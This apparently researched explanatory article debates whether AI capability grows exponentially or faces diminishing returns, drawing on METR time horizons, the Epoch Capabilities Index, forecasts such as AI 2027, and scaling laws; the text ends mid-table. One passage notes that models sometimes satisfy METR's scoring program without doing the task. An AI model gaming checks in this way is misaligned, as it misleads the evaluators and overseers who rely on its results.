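# Exponential or incremental: whether performance gains in machine learning compound or face diminishing returns

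## What "exponential" and "diminishing returns" mean for machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs which learn from examples rather than follow rules a programmer wrote. Its best-known products are large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Training requires data, researchers' labour, and compute, the arithmetic operations that specialised chips perform. Developers have increased all three for years, and the models have kept improving. Some people who study the field describe that improvement as exponential. Others point out that each further gain takes more of these inputs than the last, a pattern that economists call diminishing returns.

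The same record of progress can fit both descriptions. Sam Altman, chief executive of the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He was optimistic about this because he thinks the social and economic value of linearly rising intelligence is super-exponential. In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord noted that computer scientists usually take this same relationship, exponential resource use for linear gains, as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least by the method at hand. He still calls scaling a huge success, though one with extremely poor returns, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. Altman and Ord agree that the relationship is logarithmic but disagree about how much each gain in intelligence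 is worth.

### Five growth curves

This argument involves five kinds of curve. The table gives a general formula, an example and a short sequence of values for each.

| Curve | Formula | Example | y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bx | y = 10x | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
| Exponential | y = a·b^x | y = 2^x | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 |
| Logarithmic | y = a + b·log x | y = 10·log₂ x | 0, 10, 15.8, 20, 23.2, 25.8 |
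| Power law | y = a·x^b | y = 100·x^(−0.5) | 100, 70.7, 57.7, 50, 44.7, 40.8 |
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))) | y = 16 / (1 + 2^(4 − x)) | 1.8, 3.2, 5.3, 8, 10.7, 12.8 |

In linear growth, each step of x adds the same amount to y. In exponential growth, each step multiplies y by the same factor, so y has a fixed doubling time (one step, in the example). In logarithmic growth, each doubling of x adds the same amount to y (10, in the example), whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

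In a power law, y = ax^b, multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by a fixed factor. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute, take this form with a small negative exponent. If b = −0.05, halving the error y requires multiplying x by about a million.

The logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential. It grows fastest at its inflection point x₀, where it has reached half its ceiling L, and then flattens.

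Strictly, "diminishing returns" means that each additional unit of input brings a smaller gain than the one before. A logarithmic curve always has this property, yet it never stops rising. The claim that progress will stop therefore needs a separate argument, though people often infer it from diminishing returns alone.

### Performance over time and performance per unit of input

"Exponential" normally describes how performance grows over time, while "diminishing returns" describes how it responds to what developers put in, so both can be true at once. Suppose that a system's test score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in compute, that developers increase compute tenfold every year, and that each extra point doubles the length of task the system can finish. Task length then doubles every year, even though each extra point takes ten times as much compute as the last.

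| Year | Compute (units) | Score | Longest task (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 51 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 52 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 53 | 8 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 54 | 16 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 55 | 32 |

The score rises linearly with time but logarithmically with compute. The first extra point took 9 more units of compute, and the fifth took 90,000 more. Meanwhile, task length doubles every year.

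Task length only doubles when compute grows tenfold, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. Each extra minute of task length took 9 units of compute in the first year and 5,625 in the fifth. So returns to compute diminish even when progress is measured in task length, the one unit in which it is exponential. Someone who reports the doubling does not yet disagree with someone who reports the rising compute per extra minute.

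Gains will slow once compute stops growing tenfold a year. If developers can add only another 100,000 units a year after year 5, the next point takes nine years, and so does the next doubling of task length. The exponential growth in the table came entirely from exponential growth in compute. Without that growth, only algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less compute, could keep up the old pace.

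### What a logarithmic axis does to a curve

Charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic axis, and what a straight line means depends on which axis it is. Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal additions. On a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. An exponential curve becomes straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, a logarithmic curve when only the horizontal axis is, and a power law when both are. A steadily rising line may therefore show a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, or one that rises by a fixed amount each time the input grows tenfold.

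Ord's example is a chart that plots a model's accuracy on AIME, a set of problems for elite high-school mathematicians, against training compute and inference compute, the operations that a trained model uses to answer. The lines are straight, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so Ord writes in *The Scaling Paradox* that they show "very serious diminishing returns". He warns that charts of this type for inference compute can be highly misleading. The warning is fair for a reader who thinks in dollars, but for a developer whose budget grows tenfold at a time, each gridline is roughly one budget cycle, and the chart is a reasonable picture of what to expect.

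### What one unit of each measure means

*Loss* is the measure of prediction error that training reduces, so lower is better. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a drop of 0.69 from any starting point means that the geometric mean of p has doubled.

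*Benchmark accuracy* is the percentage of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly. It can't exceed 100%, so scores must flatten near the top even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* is a single score for each model, which the research institute Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI intends equal gaps to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

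A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can run on its own for two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Horizons also do not transfer between fields. METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times lower.

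### How the unit sets the shape

The invented table above had a real counterpart by the end of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve,

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. They then look for the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. The capability of the best models, on this scale, rose in a straight line over time. When they compared C with METR's time horizons they found a good fit (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect) for

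time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58).

GPT-4 has a C of 1.60 and GPT-5 a C of 2.65, which the formula converts to about four minutes and about three hours. The same progress is a steady rise when measured in C and a 48-fold increase when measured in time.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody knows the right unit for measuring capability. To say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, one needs a scale on which every step is the same amount of "better", just as every degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter". Test scores lack this property. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that she is 50% better.

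The essay applies this criticism most strongly to time horizons. It cites a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If hours were a linear measure of capability, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the start of computing to Opus 4.5. The essay's explanation is that the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would appear as exponential gains in hours for both people and machines. For instance, METR's staff did some tasks about ten times faster than the contractors it hired, but few would call them ten times more able.

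The ECI's straight line also depends on an assumption, but less heavily. A logistic function determines how far apart two scores lie on the capability scale, and according to the essay, a clipped straight line fits the benchmark data just as well. Using that line instead would change the details but not the overall trend.

This seems a good reason to distrust any claim that "AI capability" is exponential, or linear, without a stated unit, but it is a weaker objection to the time horizon itself. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone who wants to know how much work a system could take over may care about hours and not about some truer scale of intelligence. According to the essay, this reading is not crazy, but hours on METR's tasks are unlikely to translate neatly into useful work.

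### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Even with the unit settled, a good fit to an exponential says little about where the curve is going. A logistic curve obeys the equation

dy/dx = k·y·(1 − y/L).

While y is a small fraction of the ceiling L, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is approximately dy/dx = k·y, which describes exponential growth. The post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* uses this derivation to show why early data are of so little use for estimating L. L affects growth only through the bracket, which barely changes early on.

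Two logistic curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 can start out almost identical to the exponential 2^x. At x = 5, the exponential is at 32 and the logistic curves are at 31.0 and 31.9. At x = 10, they are at 1,024, 506 and 929. By x = 15, they are at 32,768, 970 and 7,662, and the difference is obvious. The lower curve passes its inflection point at about x = 10, where it is still half as high as the exponential. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so a single measurement at that point could miss the slowdown. Measurements of several successive models would be more likely to detect it.

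Researchers disagree over whether METR's data follow an exponential or a logistic curve. METR rejects the logistic fit because it sees no slowing, and adds that small differences in early data produce very different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to 15 of METR's frontier models and puts the inflection point in June 2025, already in the past. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the paper measures error in raw minutes, so the few newest models almost entirely determine the comparison. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which weights all models equally, and on that scale the exponential has an R² of 0.98. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, which helps it fit the data more closely. Ge and colleagues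 say that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

Newer data soon contradicted Ge and colleagues' fit. It put the inflection point in spring 2025, when the best models had horizons of around two hours. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fit implied a ceiling of around four hours. Fifteen days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about twelve hours. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) concludes that all exponentials end, but not necessarily when someone analyses them. A logistic curve with a higher ceiling would still fit the newer data well, so choosing between the curves requires an account of what drives the growth and what could exhaust it. In Ge and colleagues' account, models' basic abilities levelled off around the end of 2024, training in step-by-step reasoning then sustained the trend, and the trend will flatten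 without another breakthrough of that size.

Three broader accounts compete. Some researchers hold that capability grows exponentially and expect the doubling of time horizons to go on. Some hold that returns diminish, as the scaling laws imply, and expect the rising cost to tell. Others see the smooth trend as the sum of a growing human effort, with more people and more money finding one improvement after another. Five questions divide them:

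- whether small gains in step accuracy, the probability that a model gets one step of a longer task right, compound over long tasks;
- how hard further gains are to win in production systems, the ones that customers use every day;
- whether benchmark gains carry over to real work;
- whether compute, money and data can keep growing;
- whether AI systems can speed up AI research enough to offset the rising cost of each gain, a research feedback loop.

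## The case that AI capability grows exponentially

The exponential view starts from the length of the software tasks that the best AI models can finish, which has doubled every few months since 2019. Proponents say the doubling has not slowed and that forecasters should expect it to continue for the next year or two unless someone can name what will stop it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is one of the view's most prominent supporters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has worked it out in the most detail. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

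Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that while most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau, Silicon Valley was debating whether progress was exponential or superexponential (with a doubling time that keeps shrinking). If he could look at only one benchmark, he would choose METR's time horizon, because it covers the coding and research tasks that matter most for speeding up AI development. He also likes revenue, which he considers the hardest measure to game. By his count, the revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Todd thinks that if existing trends continue, something like AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work) is likely in three to four years.

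The case for exponential growth depends mostly on extending the past trend into the future, and its proponents defend that step the least. A good fit to past data can't rule out a coming slowdown. Proponents can point out that the trend has outlasted several changes in how developers build models, and that Ge and colleagues, who inferred a slowdown from the data, were wrong within weeks. That seems a decent reason to treat continued growth as the default, but it is a weaker reason to trust any particular rate of growth, because the rate has already changed once.

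### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has skilled humans attempt each task in its suite and records how long they take. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.

METR then has a model attempt the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Models nearly always succeed on tasks that take a person a few seconds and usually fail on tasks that take days. To summarise the pattern in between, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

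p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task in human time, and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, which is ln 4/β doublings below h.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is an example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates of its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The gap is 3.4 doublings, which makes β about 0.4. On that curve, the model has a 43% chance of finishing an eight-hour task and a 96% chance of finishing a one-minute task. Its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the 50% horizon.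 How gradual the decline is, and therefore how short the 80% horizon is, depends on how errors build up over a task, which a later section covers.

METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, with the horizon on a logarithmic axis, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

### The series and its doubling time

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows METR's estimates from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to Opus 4.6. The table extends his series to earlier and later models. The intervals shown are METR's, at 95% confidence. The one for Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

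| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5 to 66) |
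| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of about 20,000, or a little over 14 doublings in seven years. The pace varied. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months. Greenblatt (August 2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, split the record by year and found a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025, compared with roughly 210 days historically.

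In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks and drops some flawed ones. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new horizons mostly fell inside the old confidence intervals. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so their estimates still come from the old suite. With the new estimates, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole series, 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

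At least some of the apparent acceleration is probably real rather than an effect of the new suite, because Greenblatt had found a shorter doubling time on the old one. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

An extrapolated forecast depends heavily on which of these rates the forecaster picks. The table below starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and applies each of METR's three doubling times for 22 months, to the end of 2027.

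| Trend since | Doubling time | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 130 hours | 3 |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 420 hours | 10 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 2,200 hours | 55 |

All three rows show exponential growth. By the end of 2027, AI systems can do some three-week projects in the first row and projects that take a person more than a year in the last. Saying only that the trend will continue is therefore too vague to be a forecast.

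Which row to prefer depends on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The essay attributes the increase to a one-off catch-up in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a checking program rewards it for success. Developers used to use very little of their compute for this, so they could scale it up much faster than their total budgets grew. That is no longer possible once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of the budget, so the essay forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

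Todd reports that many people expect the horizon to eventually grow superexponentially, because a system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on his essay objected that people don't work like this. A junior developer who gets good at building multi-week features doesn't thereby become as good as a senior one at running a project with a million lines of code. The objection is persuasive about people, but it is unclear whether a month of work on METR's tasks is more like the senior developer's job or a long sequence of the junior's.

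### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second witness

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year since early 2024, roughly in a straight line and nearly twice as fast as before. The 2024 speed-up therefore appears in both the ECI and METR's results. It is harder to dismiss as a quirk of METR's tasks because most of the benchmarks behind the ECI are unrelated to METR.

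Gains on the ECI can be roughly converted into doublings of the time horizon. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, 24 points higher. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted gives GPT-5 a horizon 48 times as long as GPT-4's, which is 5.6 doublings. One doubling therefore corresponds to a little over four ECI points, and a gain of 15 points a year corresponds to about three and a half doublings. Rounding to five points per doubling gives three doublings a year, or one every four months. Both rates fall between METR's estimate for the period since 2023 and its estimate for the period since 2024.

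This agreement is useful evidence, but weaker than a second measurement of the horizon would be. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's horizons, so only the steadiness of the ECI's rise is independent evidence, not the number of doublings it converts to. The conversion also may not hold for models stronger than those used in the fit. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extends the conversion to the best model of 1 September 2026 and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, more than a hundred times what OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work suggest.

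Whether Mythos Preview looks like an acceleration can depend on the comparison. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Todd writes, Mythos made about six months of progress in two. Yet when outsiders converted Anthropic's numbers to Epoch AI's scale, Mythos was about on trend. Todd guessed that the two indices weight coding and mathematics differently. A commenter replied that both charts use the same data from Anthropic, and that the converted one places Mythos next to models from OpenAI and Google. If the commenter is right, Mythos was a leap for Anthropic but not for the field. That fits one of Todd's explanations, that Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up. He found this, or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat, more plausible than a lasting acceleration.

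### How well the longest horizons are known

METR can locate the point where a model succeeds half the time only if it has easier tasks that the model usually completes and harder ones that it usually fails. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to set an upper bound on its ability. The resulting interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or well over a year of progress at four months per doubling. When readers took the jump from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 as proof of an acceleration, METR's David Rein replied, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

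The shortage of long tasks is an old problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. On that suite, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR called likely noise. On the enlarged suite, the limit for the same model fell to 10.4 hours, so adding long tasks helps. But Mythos Preview then reached the edge of the enlarged suite, where the longest task takes about 30 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos neither confirms nor refutes Todd's prediction of a 50% horizon of around 40 hours.

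METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. METR treats each task's human time as exact, though it may come from only a few attempts and leaves out the people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reworks the analysis to allow for this. Counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human testers as a group were faster or slower than usual by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

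However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. One possible error of this kind, which ErnestScribbler raises but could not test, is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

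### The 50% bar and the choice of tasks

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the success threshold in METR's chart. After METR published its result for Mythos, some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus answers that this is true only at the arbitrary 50% success level, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He argues that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI, and that a chart based on a 50% success rate doesn't address it.

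This is clearly right about the level of capability. The curve for Opus 4.5 would put its 95% horizon at about two minutes, though METR publishes no such figure and the tail of a fitted curve is a poor guide to rare failures. The objection has less force against exponential growth, because a higher bar lowers the line but, as Marcus grants, the 80% chart has the same general shape. The two measures can still differ sharply from one model to the next. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon roughly doubled on the old suite, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. Three months later Opus 4.6 reached about an hour at 80%, so the 80% line alone would have shown a plateau in late 2025 and then a jump.

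Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, rather than from larger models. The source of the gain may not matter to an employer who wants the work done, but it matters for extrapolation, because a trend that has switched from one source of improvement to another will continue only if developers keep finding new ones.

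Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His main complaints are that METR's human times come from what he calls an exceedingly small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers, and that the tasks are contrived. The first complaint mostly concerns the level of the horizons, because errors in the human times have little effect on the slope. The second is stronger, and METR had already made much of the same argument. Its original paper lists ways in which its tasks differ from real work: a program can score all of them, none involves other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake.

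Any of these features could make the tasks easier than real work of the same length. If they inflate METR's time horizons by a constant factor, the doubling time again doesn't change. But the factor may well grow with task length, because a ten-minute task at work is often as self-contained as a benchmark question, while a three-month project almost never is. If so, the length of useful tasks AI can complete is growing more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

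Because scoring is automatic, a model sometimes finds a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR has to decide whether to count such a run as a success, a failure or no result, and the horizon depends on that decision. There are so few long tasks that reclassifying a handful of runs could substantially change the estimate for a frontier model.

METR's fullest response so far has been to change what it tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than any in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially,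 but the models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

So the update supports the exponential view where it was already strongest, on tasks that a program can check. It also gives Witkin's complaint some empirical backing. But poor results at one point in time don't show that judgment is improving slowly. In 2019 the best model's coding horizon was two seconds, and no one could have worked out from that figure alone how fast it would grow. Repeated measurements of the open-ended tasks would show how fast judgment is improving.

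### What earlier forecasts got wrong

Extrapolations of AI progress have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two members of the AI Futures Project, checked their scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, further data had raised their preliminary figure to about 75%. The scenario's superexponential line for time horizons was also too high. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter called β-redex read that line as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about a ninth as long.

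Greenblatt reports a similar forecasting miss. Before 2025, he found some of the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, and they implied that the 50% horizon could reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, so he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. Opus 4.6 comfortably passed eight hours six months after he wrote that.

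Forecasters who trusted the slow trend were no more accurate. With a doubling time of seven months, the time horizon should have grown from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to about 2 hours 40 minutes by February 2026. The actual estimate was 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. The AI Futures Project also sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. Over the first three months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

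By August the group had lost some confidence in extrapolating from time horizons. Witkin quotes it as having earlier called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend should be superexponential as developers add compute and better methods, so their predictions differ vastly. The group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

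That approach soon proved wrong too, this time by predicting progress that was too slow. In November METR estimated that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic substantially, a finding relevant to the research feedback loop. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

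They responded with several simple extrapolations of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

| What they extrapolate | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its skill at judging which research is worth doing, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
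| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The growth in speed-up per ECI point, in a straight line | July or December 2027 |

All the contributors now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The dates in the table are within about a year of one another, but that is weaker confirmation than it looks because several of the extrapolations rely on what Anthropic or its staff report about themselves. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the staff may be too optimistic. They also call METR's study of Anthropic the biggest single influence on their forecasts. None of the four rows is an extrapolation of the time horizon. The case for very fast progress in 2027 now depends much less on the time-horizon chart that made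 the exponential view famous, and more on how much AI already contributes to AI research.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, since the past data are noisy and a small error in estimating how fast an exponential is accelerating can shift the predicted date a long way. This problem applies to every forecast of this type.

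## The case that each further gain costs more: the evidence of scaling laws

Time-horizon charts don't show how much compute each improvement took, but scaling laws do. Under these laws, each further gain takes more compute than the last, which hardly anyone in the debate disputes. It is less clear how steeply the required compute rises. The two best-known fits imply increases of about a millionfold and about ninetyfold for gains that could both be described as halving the error. People also often use "diminishing returns" to mean that new models have done worse than the laws predicted, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

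### A power law with a very small exponent

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The team measured each model's loss on text it had not been trained on.

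Three power laws fitted the results closely:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute. Each formula applies when its input alone limits the model, so the first assumes plentiful data, the second a large enough model, and the third the best division of compute between model size and data. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants with no deeper meaning, since their values depend on how the software splits text into tokens. The exponents determine how much each input must grow to reduce the loss by a given proportion.

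| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss when the input doubles | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times |

If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, halving it takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, times as much compute, which is about a million times. From a starting loss of 4.0, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.43, the next by 0.39 and the third by 0.35, although each step adds ten times as much compute as the one before.

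Kaplan and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves, writing that because the relationships are power laws, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". One of the ten authors was Dario Amodei, now among the best-known supporters of the exponential view. The people who built the case for scaling, not its sceptics, discovered the diminishing returns. They knew the exponent and thought the gains were worth the expense.

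The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, but the team had no solid theory of why, and warned that without one it is difficult to know when to trust the trend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, similarly argues that a scaling law is a local description of the data and not a universal theorem, because slopes differ from one experimental setting to another.

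### The part of the loss that no model can remove

No model can predict text perfectly, because the first chapter of a novel, for example, doesn't determine what the author will name a character in the second. The loss therefore has a floor above zero. Kaplan's formulas omit this floor, so under them the loss would approach zero as compute grew. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their data but wrote that it had to come eventually.

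Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into their formula. The team, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Only the last two terms can shrink, and their sum is the removable loss.

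Getting from this formula to compute takes one more fact. Training uses about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and for a fixed budget a larger model means less text. At the best split, shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The two terms then stay in proportion as the budget grows, and both shrink as C^(−γ), where

γ = αβ / (α + β).

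The published exponents give γ = 0.154. Halving the removable loss then takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute.

The published fit contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Its confidence intervals were also implausibly narrow. Intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. A member of that team then explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors where it should have summed them, and so stopped before it reached the best values. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the mismatch look worse.

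The corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They give γ = 0.178, which lowers the compute needed to halve the removable loss to about 49 times the starting amount. If both exponents are off by one standard error in the same direction, the multiple is between about 40 and 60.

Researchers are also still revising the form of the equation. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links model size to data, and raises R² from 0.995 to 0.998 on one collection of training runs. The difference is tiny within the measured range, but formulas that agree there can diverge when extrapolated a thousandfold.

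### Why one answer is a million and the other is ninety

| Fit | What halves | Exponent on compute | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | the whole loss | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
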